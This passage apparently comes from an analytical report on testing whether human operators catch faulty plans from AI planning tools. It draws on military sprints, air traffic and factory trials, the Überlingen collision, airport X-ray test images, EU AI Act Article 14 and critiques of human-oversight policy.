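The result also does not show that the developers had solved the problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced effects such as airfield closures by hand, and the fault that Claude described in DASH 2 had fewer chances to appear in DASH 3. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus of the experiment, although another officer, quoted in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, said it was important to include.

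### The missing figure

None of the Air Force's published accounts of the sprints gives the share of invalid machine plans that operators caught. The data may exist, because the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing measured operator performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2. However, the U.S. Department of War published only the general conclusion that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre.

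The figures on generation can't substitute for it. For example, the hurried operator from the earlier 200-plan case, who accepts 84% of sound plans and 56% of faulty ones, could review 1,000 plans from a tool like the weaker one in DASH 2 and 1,000 from a tool like the best one in DASH 3.

| | 70% of plans valid | 97% of plans valid |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans proposed | 300 | 30 |
| Faulty plans stopped | 132 | 13 |
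| Sound plans refused | 112 | 155 |
| Faulty share of the approved plans | 22% | 2% |

The approved plans in the second column are far better, entirely because of the tool. The review has become less useful, since the operator now rejects about 12 sound plans for every faulty one stopped. The table probably still overstates how useful the review is, because it assumes that people catch the same share of faults when faults are rare.

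The operators' comments suggest that they would have edited many plans rather than approving them unchanged. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the team a starting point. If so, the most useful measurement would be the validity of the final plan after the operator had worked on it, along with the time that work took. If a tool saves 18 minutes of planning but the operator needs ten minutes to find the missing 20%, the net saving is at most eight minutes.

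Later exercises have continued to emphasise speed. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force tested several tools together in May 2026. Ohlund said early trends again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. For a later sprint, researchers built software that immediately gave vendors and operators measurements of how each run had gone. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) quotes Ohlund's plan to give operators ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to real command, but they would make it harder to count how often operators wrongly accept a plan.

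The missing figure will matter more if the Air Force changes the operator's role as it expects to. Ohlund distinguishes a human "in the loop", who helps create the options, from a human "on the loop", who makes final decisions after the computer has recommended, sorted and prioritised everything. The work of a human on the loop is almost entirely review.

### Trials in European control rooms

European projects have given more attention to measuring the operator. The AI4REALNET protocol has 62 indicators, which cover workload and trust as well as technical performance. It also lets researchers disturb the simulated network and measure how well it recovers. Researchers could also use a disturbance as a planted fault by hiding it from the planning software, because they would then know exactly why the resulting plan was wrong.

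The grid's recovery alone wouldn't show whether the operator had judged the plan correctly. The grid could recover because the operator rejected a faulty plan, because the plan was sound, or because protective equipment acted in time. CORDIS reports that the project had defined its protocol and built the platform for human trials by September 2025, but gives no results from operators.

ASTRA is an AI system that predicts up to an hour ahead where air traffic will become unusually complex, and proposes changes to the height, speed or route of flights to reduce that complexity. In *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026) tested it in real-time simulations with controllers, their supervisors and traffic flow managers. They report that ASTRA's solutions reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity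 and safety, and in most cases lowered fuel use. Participants liked the display but wanted better coordination between roles and more realistic scenarios.

Those benefits come from using ASTRA's solutions, so they would look the same whether staff had checked each solution or accepted it unchecked. The phrase "in most cases" implies that some solutions did not save fuel, and researchers could usefully examine whether staff treated those differently. An hour's warning also gives people much more time than a controller has when two aircraft are converging, so good results with ASTRA would be weak evidence about review in the last few minutes.

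CODA, another European air traffic project, predicts a controller's mental state and uses the prediction to adapt the automation. The Universidad Politécnica de Madrid reports that the project's final validation included a concept workshop, a small real-time simulation and an exercise with controllers. These showed improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and controllers gave positive feedback on their situational awareness and how the system allocated tasks. The work was a test of feasibility, taking the idea from the first to the second level of a nine-level scale of technological maturity.

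A system of this kind could reduce time pressure by removing other duties when a controller has a difficult plan to review. But it could do harm if it responded to overload by handing decisions to the machine, because the controller would then review least when faults were easiest to miss. Planting a few faulty proposals in periods of high and low predicted workload would show which happens.

### Examining the machine like a trainee

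NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, has worked with universities on a test in which AI agents sit the practical part of the basic course for trainee controllers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put each agent in control of simulated traffic for three half-hour exercises. Instructors watched, graded the agent on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and recorded the reasons for each grade. A certified assessor then gave an overall verdict of satisfactory or unsatisfactory on each competency.

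In January 2025, Hawk, an agent that follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, was unsatisfactory on all four criteria. Falcon, which uses an optimiser to search for efficient routes, passed only on coordination. In August, after its developers had revised it in response to the instructors' comments, Hawk passed on everything except safety.

Hawk failed even though it had kept all the aircraft far enough apart, because the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six occasions when it had not *ensured* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that remain safe even if no further instruction follows, for example by holding a climbing aircraft 1,000 feet below another until their paths have crossed. An instruction that relies on both aircraft flying exactly as predicted may work every time in a simulator, and a reviewer who checks only the predicted distances would approve it.

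Carvell and colleagues also tested how closely instructors agree, which matters for trials that use expert panels to decide the right answers. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and their grades were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. This correlation is well above chance, but instructors can still disagree over individual cases, so a trial that relied on one expert's verdict would include a good deal of error.

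In this framework, instructors assess the planner. They had half an hour to observe and no duty to stop anything, so their success in spotting Hawk's lapses doesn't show how a working controller would cope. The recordings would be well suited to a study of review, though. Researchers could pause a run just before each of the seven lapses and before a sample of good instructions, give a new group of controllers either ten seconds or a minute to approve or refuse the next instruction, and score their decisions against the assessor's report.

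### When the researchers are the operators

*From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a factory system that includes an operator approval step. The system adjusts four virtual production lines on which robots sort surgical instruments. A language model turns an operator's typed request into a structured specification, and the system generates three candidate strategies and runs them in a digital twin, a simulation that stands in for the physical lines. It discards candidates that break a mandatory constraint and recommends the best of the rest, which the operator can accept, revise or cancel.

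The researchers played the operator themselves and later judged whether each test had gone as it should. Of 28 tests of the workflow, 18 met expectations, including some in which the right result was a refusal. The system intercepted seven of eight invalid inputs. In the eighth, the researchers requested a target on production line "−2", and the workflow stopped only when a test script cancelled it.

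The most instructive failure began with a request to give priority to instruments other than scissors. The language model translated this as first come, first served. The digital twin then simulated the wrong rule and correctly reported no deviation from it. The system eventually rejected the candidates, but only because they were too slow. If they had been faster, the operator would have received a plan that followed the wrong rule, with a clean simulation report. This is a new kind of goal fault, because the operator had stated the goal and the software mistranslated it. To catch it, the operator has to compare the plan with the original request, and a summary that contains only the translated rule would hide the difference.

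Four test records reached the final human review, and all four passed. This result cannot show how well people catch faults, because the reviewers had no plan known to be faulty and the four records came from only three separate simulations. The researchers also knew what each test was for and what a correct outcome would look like, which an operator at work would not. Ko and Lin leave the effect on erroneous decisions and the human effort involved to later studies.

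Ko and Lin's simulation took an average of 164 seconds, excluding start-up, so a dispatcher with three minutes to decide would have about 16 seconds left to read the results. The delay hardly matters for a production change planned an hour ahead, and they recommend the system for adjustments that can be simulated in advance.

### What approval logs leave out

Once a planning system is in service, its log usually records each plan, the operator's answer and the time. These records come from real work, in large numbers and at no extra cost, but they don't show which plans were faulty. Two invented control rooms can have identical logs:

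| | Control room 1 | Control room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 960 | 960 |
| Plans changed or rejected | 40 | 40 |
| Faulty plans among the 1,000 (not in the log) | 20 | 100 |
| Faulty plans stopped (not in the log) | 20 | 10 |
| Faulty plans approved (not in the log) | 0 | 90 |

The approval rate is 96% in both rooms. In the first, operators catch every fault, although they also change 20 sound plans. In the second, they miss nine out of ten faults. Someone could therefore cite the 96% as evidence of either good software or rubber-stamping.

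A change in the override rate over time is equally ambiguous. If overrides fall from 8% to 4% in a year, the software may have improved, operators may have learned to trust it, or they may have stopped checking its plans. Overrides are also a poor measure of faults, because operators reject workable plans for reasons of style. Controllers in MUFASA did this even when the plans were replays of their own solutions.

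Outcomes are limited evidence of whether an operator judged a plan correctly. Faults in an approved plan may show up as delays or alarms when it runs, but goal faults such as the missed connection may not show up at all. If the operator rejects a plan, nobody learns what it would have done.

Automatic scoring of logs adds its own errors. Ko and Lin reviewed each case after their scripts had scored it. They found that four of the 18 tests the scripts had passed were failures, and that the scripts had also failed three correct responses. In one of the four, the invalid request for line "−2", the script counted its own cancellation as a successful rejection. A system with a timeout can produce the same error in an ordinary log by recording expired plans as refused by operators.

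Timestamps can at least reveal approvals that were too quick. If comparing the entry times in a plan takes 20 seconds and the operator approves it two seconds after opening it, the operator can't have completed that check on that screen. A longer interval doesn't show that the operator made the check, because a plan can stay open for five minutes while the operator is on the telephone.

The best remedy is for an expert panel to audit a random sample of approved plans. In control room 2, a sample of 100 would contain about nine faulty plans, enough to reveal a problem. But if the experts find no faults in 100 of the 960 approved plans, as many as 26 of the 960 could still be faulty at the 95% confidence level. If the audit also confirms that operators stopped 20 faulty plans, they could have wrongly accepted anywhere from none to 57% of all faulty plans (26 of 46). When faults are rare, an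 organisation has to audit most of the approved plans before it can tell much about how well operators catch them.

Air traffic control produces little that such a log could record. Operational tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but Carvell and colleagues note that they don't suggest what the controller should do. By contrast, collision avoidance systems in the cockpit have long proposed actions to pilots who have only seconds to respond.

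### Thirty-six seconds over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were on converging paths at the same height above southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation described what followed in its 2004 report.

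The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb command to the Tupolev's crew and a descend command to the Boeing's crew, who followed it. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew continued down. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS command, killing all 71 people on board.

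In laboratory terms, the crew's decision was a wrong rejection. Yet they had some reason to follow the controller's instruction, since a controller normally has the wider view of the traffic. They could not see that TCAS had made a joint plan for two aircraft, that the other crew was already carrying out its half, or that the controller knew nothing about it. A careful check would have required information they could not get in time. TCAS is designed for pilots to begin responding within about five seconds, so the time available for review was much shorter than the 36 seconds before the collision.

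Besides the crew's decision, the investigators faulted the incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS and air traffic control's failure to notice the conflict in time. While the investigation was still in progress, they recommended that pilots follow TCAS commands even when a controller says otherwise. Under that rule, pilots no longer review the command before acting on it. This is defensible for a narrow system that coordinates both aircraft and has a long record of testing, but much less so for software that can plan for the wrong goal.

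One accident can't show how often crews judge such commands correctly, because investigators study the cases that end badly. It does show that a log of the crew's response would record a single refusal and omit the controller's conflicting instruction and the other aircraft's descent.

### Test images in airport X-ray screening

Airports use threat image projection to measure how well screeners detect threats during ordinary work. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener doesn't know which images have been altered. If the screener flags the bag, the software identifies the threat as artificial, and the screener checks the original image. If the screener clears the bag, the software reports the miss. Because the airport knows where every artificial threat was, it can calculate each screener's detection rate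 without sending test objects through the checkpoint.

The method has limits that would also apply to plan review. Screeners can learn to recognise images from a small library, and the detection rate covers only the kinds of threat in that library. Artificial threats are far more common than real ones, so they probably keep screeners more alert. Airports may welcome that effect, but the measured rate may then overstate how well screeners detect threats when the test images are switched off.

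A planted fault in a live plan could work similarly. The software would hold back the real plan, show the operator an altered copy, record the answer, and then reveal the test and present the original. The main difference is that an artificial gun can't leave the checkpoint, whereas an altered plan would normally take effect if the operator missed the fault and approved it. A separate safeguard therefore has to intercept every altered copy.

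The size of that risk depends on how often the safeguard fails. Suppose a control centre reviews 500 plans a day and alters 1% of them, or 1,825 a year, and operators wrongly accept 40% of those. If the interception fails once in 10,000 times, an altered plan will take effect about once in 14 years. If it fails once in 100 times, one will take effect about seven times a year. Other people can also act on an altered plan before the software withdraws it, for example if a dispatcher telephones a driver about a false platform change.

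The harder problem is that reviewing an altered plan takes time needed for the real one. If each check takes two minutes, a dispatcher with a five-minute deadline has three minutes left for the real plan, but one with a three-minute deadline has only one. The centre could therefore plant faults safely only in plans with time to spare, and would learn least about hurried reviews, which are its main concern. It could instead show a false early deadline on a plan that isn't urgent, but operators who discovered this might start to doubt real deadlines.

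Operators who assume that every odd plan is a test may also reject a plan with a real fault without reporting it, and an out-of-date running time could then go on causing faulty plans. Requiring a brief reason for each rejection would reduce that danger, but it would take a few more seconds.

In return, the centre would collect evidence faster than any simulator could. At five altered plans a day, it would reach the 299 faulty plans in the earlier sample-size calculation in about two months. Each of 20 operators would encounter about 15 faults in that time, few enough that the faults would still be somewhat unexpected.

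Many centres could test how well operators catch feasibility faults more safely, and without deception, by running an automatic constraint checker after the operator's decision instead of before it, and blocking any approved plan that fails. The faults would be ones the software made itself, at their natural rate, and each approval that the checker blocked would count as a wrong acceptance. Operators would spend some time on plans that the checker could have removed first, so a centre might do this only for a sample of plans in quiet periods. The checker would not detect goal faults. To study those, the centre could use a separate screen to replay past cases that experts have already judged, with a realistic time limit, though operators would know they were being tested.

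## What trial results show about whether human review is adequate

An organisation that wants to know whether human review is adequate needs to start with a claim that a trial could prove wrong. For a railway, the claim might be:

*When qualified dispatchers review plans for up to ten trains, with two minutes for each plan and no more than 20 plans an hour, they approve fewer than 5% of the plans that contain a serious fault. They refuse no more than 10% of sound plans, and their reviews add no more than a minute of delay per plan on average.*

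The railway also has to define a serious fault, for example as one that would delay a train by more than half an hour. The claim needs a limit on wrong rejections, because otherwise a dispatcher who refused every plan would pass. It also has to specify the time limit and workload, or the railway could cite results from dispatchers who had little work and plenty of time.

The 5% limit should depend on how much harm the railway can tolerate. If the software produces 40 seriously faulty plans a year and dispatchers approve 5% of them, two take effect. At the same rate, 20 would take effect if it produced 400. A railway that can tolerate only two a year would then need a limit of 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that dispatchers meet that limit, a trial would need 598 faulty plans with no wrong acceptances.

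Review can be useful but still inadequate. Dispatchers who stop 60% of serious faults prevent a lot of harm, but they approve the other 40%, far above the 5% limit, so the railway needs another way to deal with those faults.

### From the trial to the control room

Suppose the dispatchers in a trial meet all the limits. To conclude that dispatchers will also meet them at work, the railway has to assume that:

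- the trial's plans, and the time for reviewing them, match those at work
- operators stop the same share of faults when faults are as rare as they are at work
- the participants review plans no better than the staff who will do the job
- staff will still review plans in the same way months later
- the software will keep making the same kinds of fault.

The assumption about plans and time can fail even if every plan in the trial comes from real work. In the earlier example of an operator who receives 20 plans an hour, each with a five-minute deadline, 29% of plans reach the deadline before the review starts. Under management by exception, those plans take effect unreviewed. If the operator stops 60% of the faulty plans that remain, only about 43% of all faulty plans are stopped. A trial that presents one plan at a time, with five minutes for each, would give a figure of 60% because no plan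 would have to wait for review.

### Twenty faulty plans in a thousand

When faults are rare, a smaller share of rejections is justified, and the operator probably behaves differently too. With ample time, the operator in the 200-plan example accepted 90% of sound plans and rejected 60% of faulty ones. Suppose the same operator reviews 1,000 plans at work, of which 20 are faulty. At the same rates, the operator rejects 12 faulty plans, approves the other 8, and also rejects 98 of the 980 sound ones. Only 12 of the 110 rejections, or about 11%, are justified.

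| | Trial: 200 plans | Work: 1,000 plans, same rates | Work: 1,000 plans, fewer rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans stopped | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Faulty plans approved | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Sound plans refused | 15 of 150 | 98 of 980 | 20 of 980 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 67% | 11% | 23% |

Whether this review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error causes. If every rejection causes two minutes of delay, the 110 rejections add 220 minutes. The review then reduces total delay only if the 12 faults would have caused more than about 18 minutes each on average. This calculation excludes the operator's time.

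The last column shows why operators at work may stop fewer than 60% of faulty plans. An operator who finds that eight out of nine rejections were unnecessary has a good reason to reject less often, and a manager who sees the delays has a good reason to encourage this. If the operator's sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of 1.53) but they reject only 2% of sound plans, the share of faulty plans stopped falls from 60% to about 30%. The share of rejections that are justified rises from about one in nine to 23%, but 14 faulty plans take effect instead of 8. Sensitivity may also fall if the operator's attention drifts, as it did in some of the experiments on rare targets.

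The 30% shows how much the result could change without any loss of skill, but it is not a forecast. To measure the actual change, the railway needs a trial in which faults are about as rare as they are at work, or a way of planting faults safely in live plans.

### Staff, habits and software updates

Participants in a trial may be better prepared than ordinary staff. In the Air Force's DASH sprints, for example, operators had helped to refine the tools they used. A claim that human review is adequate also has to hold for a dispatcher at the end of a night shift, or one just back from three weeks' leave.

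An average can also hide large differences between dispatchers. If a group stops 60% of faulty plans, half of its members might stop 80% and the other half 40%. A trial with 15 faults per person is too small to identify the weaker reviewers, since someone who stops 9 of 15 could have a true rate anywhere from 32% to 84% (a 95% confidence interval). The railway can use such a trial to judge the group, but not to decide who may work alone.

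Reviewing habits may change over several months. A person using a reliable system can sensibly turn to other tasks, but if nothing goes wrong for a while, this can develop into what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the person may then lack self-control or the right intentions for the job. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms can shift over time, and recommends monitoring after a system enters service.

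A one-day trial can't detect a gradual change in the share of faults that dispatchers stop. If that share fell by two percentage points a month, it would go from 60% to 36% in a year. Repeating the trial after six months and a year, with new faults, would reveal the decline.

Finally, an update that improves the software can lower the share of faulty plans that operators stop, even if the operators are as skilled as before. Suppose 10 of the 20 faulty plans have feasibility faults and 10 have goal faults, and that operators stop 88% of the feasibility faults and 32% of the goal faults, as the unhurried operator did. They stop 60% of the faulty plans overall and approve about 8. If an update then removes every feasibility fault, they stop only 32% of the 10 faulty plans that remain and approve about 7.

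Updates of this size are realistic, because a single correction would have removed most of one DASH vendor's invalid recommendations. An organisation should therefore decide in advance which software changes require a new trial. It should also report results separately for each type of fault, so that it can recalculate the overall result when the mix of faults changes.

### Why failing a trial can show more than passing one

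Most trials are easier than real work because faults are frequent, operators have few other duties, and they know that someone is watching. If dispatchers approve 40% of seriously faulty plans in a trial, they will probably do no better on a busy night, so the result is strong evidence that their review is inadequate. If they approve only 2%, the railway still has to show that the result applies to harder conditions.

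| | Operators meet the limits | Operators miss the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial easier than work | Supports the claim only for the conditions tested | Strong evidence against the arrangement |
| Trial harder than work | Strong evidence for the arrangement | Weak evidence against it |

It also takes far fewer faulty plans to refute a strict limit than to support one. Supporting a 1% limit takes the 299 faulty plans in the earlier calculation, but if operators approve two of the first ten, that is already strong evidence against it. If the true rate were 1% and decisions were independent, operators would approve two or more faulty plans in ten only about 0.4% of the time. A railway could therefore begin with a small, cheap trial and pay for a large one only if the first results are consistent with the limit.

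Before treating a failure as decisive, the railway has to check that the conditions were favourable. The students in the vehicle task rejected about 73% of wrong recommendations and would easily fail a 5% limit. But they had little training and little at stake, so their result is weak evidence about dispatchers. Olson and Sarter's experiment is stronger evidence because its participants were qualified pilots.

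A failure counts only against the arrangement tested, since the same people might pass with five minutes per plan instead of two. Changing one condition at a time would show what needs fixing. However, an organisation that keeps adjusting and retesting can pass by luck. If an inadequate arrangement has a 10% chance of passing each trial, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The organisation should publish every attempt and confirm any pass with a new set of faults.

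### Comparing review with other safeguards

If review alone is inadequate, the organisation could add an automatic constraint checker, extend the deadline, give each operator fewer plans, or make plans lapse when time runs out. To compare these options, experimenters would test each one on the same plans, with the same faults and arrival times. They would count the faulty plans that took effect and the sound plans that operators or the timeout rule blocked, and measure the total delay and staff hours.

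The queueing example suggests what they might find. Suppose again that 20 plans in 1,000 are faulty and that half of those have feasibility faults. Suppose also that operators review any plan they can start before its deadline at the same rates as the unhurried operator.

| Arrangement | Faulty plans that take effect (of 20) | Sound plans blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 plans an hour, five-minute deadline, plans proceed at timeout | 11 | 70 |
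| The same, with an automatic constraint checker | 8 | 70 |
| The same, with a ten-minute deadline | 10 | 86 |
| The same, with ten plans an hour per operator | 9 | 92 |
| The same, but plans lapse at timeout | 6 | 354 |

Making plans lapse stops the most faults, but it blocks over a third of the sound plans. Compared with letting plans proceed, it prevents about 6 more faulty plans from taking effect and holds up 284 more sound ones. If each blocked plan causes a two-minute delay, making plans lapse is worthwhile only if a faulty plan would cause more than about 98 minutes of delay. This calculation assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true on a power grid.

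The checker looks best on these figures because it stops more faults without blocking any extra sound plans or needing more staff. Extending the deadline and halving the number of plans have smaller benefits, partly because the calculation assumes that operators review no better with more time. The trial would have to measure whether extra time improves their review. If detection rose from 60% to 75% when operators had half as many plans to review, about 6 faulty plans would take effect instead of 9, and the extra staff might be worth paying for.

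Software can also give operators fewer plans by choosing which ones they review. Sterz and colleagues list this among the design features that could help, along with letting people slow the system's output and adding fail-safe modes. They describe a related method in which a machine proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and machines together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set.

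The danger is that a faulty plan may never reach the operator. Suppose the software selects 200 of the 1,000 plans for review, including 16 of the 20 faulty ones. To stop 12 faults, as before, the operator has to catch 75% of those 16 instead of 60% of all 20. This may be achievable, since the operator has five times as long for each plan and 8% of the plans are now faulty instead of 2%. But if the software selects plans by looking for broken constraints, most of the four faulty plans it misses will probably have goal faults.

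*Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) argues that meaningful human control depends on when people make decisions and how much time they have for informed judgement. It recommends deciding in advance when people should intervene, and adjusting how much the machine does alone to suit the urgency and workload. These guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, so they are useful for choosing what to test but don't show how many faults each change would stop.

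### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category with stricter rules. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it, or both.

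The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

Article 14 does not specify a performance test, a minimum detection rate or a time limit for review. A dispatcher could understand the software, know about automation bias and have a working reject button, yet still approve 40% of faulty plans. The article leaves open whether that counts as "effective" oversight. Awareness of automation bias is an especially weak substitute for a test, because in research cited by Green the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

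For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, the article requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Even for these systems, it doesn't specify how often the two reviewers must be right.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I.

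Some planning software may fall outside the rules even then. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The regulation's introductory text also narrows what counts as a "safety component", which helps determine whether certain systems are high-risk. Systems that the provider intends solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency don't count as safety components.

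The distinction could matter for scheduling tools. A railway might buy one to improve punctuality and then rely on dispatchers to stop any unsafe plans it produces. For aviation, the regulation requires future EU rules on AI safety components to take the high-risk requirements into account.

More detailed guidance may fill part of the gap. The amending regulation provides for Commission guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN, the German standards body, says the draft's requirements and guidance are not specific to any sector. A general standard could still require each organisation to set its own limit and test whether staff meet it, since a single detection rate would make little sense for both hospitals and railways.

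Sterz and colleagues, who analysed an almost final version of the Act in 2024, criticise Article 14 for mixing concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system's limitations. They also point out that it mentions the system's output but not its input. This is a serious omission for plan review, because an operator may need to see an out-of-date running time in the input to recognise that the plan is faulty.

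Following a technical standard would create only a presumption that a system complies with the Act. Sterz and colleagues expect that in a dispute, courts will have to decide whether the oversight was effective. An operator trial with a precise claim would give a court evidence to examine, but the court would still have to decide what rate of wrong acceptances was tolerable.

### Green's objection

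Green argues that requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He found that none required a test of how well people and the algorithm worked together before an agency adopted it.

He first reviews research on people who use algorithmic advice and concludes that they cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often make worse decisions when they override the algorithm. He then argues that requiring oversight gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

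One of Green's examples is the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies that supplied the technology more responsible, because they had chosen to use it.

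Green also points out that some guidance treats frequent human disagreement as a sign of meaningful oversight. A regulator that demanded frequent overrides could prefer a worse reviewer to a better one. In the 1,000-plan example, a perfect reviewer would override only the 20 faulty plans, or 2%, while the operator overrides 11% and still approves 8 faulty ones.

Green proposes instead that agencies justify each algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it. An agency that planned to rely on human oversight would first test it in experiments with laypeople, then with the practitioners who would do the job, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. Oversight would be assumed not to work until the agency showed otherwise.

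Green's claim that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself applies less well to plans. A dispatcher can compare two entry times and see that they are less than four minutes apart, whereas a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Checking constraints is much easier than making a plan, so people may do it well even when the software is the better planner. Green's claim is stronger when the operator has to decide whether a better plan exists, because that requires a search that the software does faster.

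He would also object to using people to catch faults that a developer could remove. If an algorithm leaves out something important, he says, the remedy is to change it or, if that isn't possible, to stop using it. This argument is convincing for any fault that a constraint checker could catch, but less so for goal faults that no developer has foreseen.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism, but argue that nobody can decide whether oversight works without first defining effectiveness. They propose four conditions that an overseer must meet. Applying these conditions to a dispatcher suggests what a trial should measure.

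| Condition | What a dispatcher needs | Closest requirement in Article 14 | What a trial can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change or stop the plan that still works at that moment | Override or stop the system | Whether a rejection takes effect before the train moves |
| Epistemic access: knowing enough about the situation | The entry times, connections and likely effects of a change | Understand the system and interpret its output | Whether the dispatcher found the evidence of the fault |
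| Self-control | Enough alertness and freedom to follow through on a decision | Awareness of automation bias | Detection late in a shift or after long runs of sound plans |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to prevent harm, without a strong conflicting interest | Little direct equivalent | Whether pay or punctuality targets change decisions |

Time pressure mainly limits what the dispatcher can find out, because there may be no time to look up a connection. In extreme cases, it also removes the dispatcher's ability to change the outcome. A dispatcher who has only a fraction of a second to veto a plan may be unable to do so, even though the button works.

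A rule meant to improve oversight can also weaken one of the conditions for it. Sterz and colleagues note that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may leave an output alone because they think they couldn't explain the override well. A dispatcher with ten seconds left might approve a doubtful plan for the same reason. A trial could compare asking for the reason for an override immediately with asking at the end of the shift.

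The main weakness of the four conditions is that they depend on vague words such as "sufficient" and "fitting". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness by arguing that different settings need different levels of oversight, but they don't say how much is enough. An organisation could therefore complete a checklist of the four conditions without learning how many faults its operators stop.

Later frameworks have the same limitation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and draws on workshops and job-design research to recommend making oversight work meaningful and motivating. Chirgwin's *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* (2026) proposes an index that combines clear decision roles, sustainable mental demands and psychological safety, but leaves validation to future research. Motivated staff with clear roles may well catch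 more faults, but an organisation would still need to compare the scores with detection rates before using them as evidence of safety.

### What trials add to each side

Operator trials support Green's view that organisations should have to prove that oversight works. Pilots often missed problems under time pressure, and more detailed displays helped students accept good advice but did not reliably help them reject bad advice. An organisation therefore can't assume that a qualified person with a veto will stop most faulty plans.

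The students and the West Point cadets both did far better than someone who accepts every recommendation, so the trials don't show that human review is worthless, although neither group was reviewing real plans. Review that stops 60% of faulty plans may be a valuable addition to a checker and a safe default, provided that the organisation doesn't rely on it to stop the other 40%.

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues suggest possible explanations for why reviewers miss a problem, and trials are also the best way to find out which one is right. If dispatchers miss a connection with a two-minute limit but find it with five minutes, they lacked the time to get the necessary information. If they miss it with both limits, the organisation should look at the display, the training or the dispatchers' incentives.

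Green's deepest objection is that even perfect oversight could legitimise a system that violates rights or entrenches inequality, because critics would find it harder to argue against using the system at all. This concern is less pressing for a tool that reschedules trains than for one that recommends military targets. No trial of operator performance can test the objection, because a trial can measure how often officers catch a wrong recommendation but not whether a machine should recommend targets.

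A published trial could also give false reassurance of the kind Green describes. A supplier might advertise that operators "caught 95% of errors" without mentioning that one plan in four was faulty and that operators had ten minutes to review each one. Regulators and buyers should therefore ask for the full claim, including the trial conditions and how often operators rejected sound plans.

With those details, a trial can also make it harder to blame the operator unfairly. Suppose a railway knows from its own trial that good dispatchers approve 8 of every 20 faulty plans, and introduces the software with no other safeguard. If a dispatcher then approves a faulty plan and an accident follows, the railway had reason to expect such a mistake. Investigators should still ask what the dispatcher did, but they should also ask why the railway accepted an arrangement in which such mistakes were routine.
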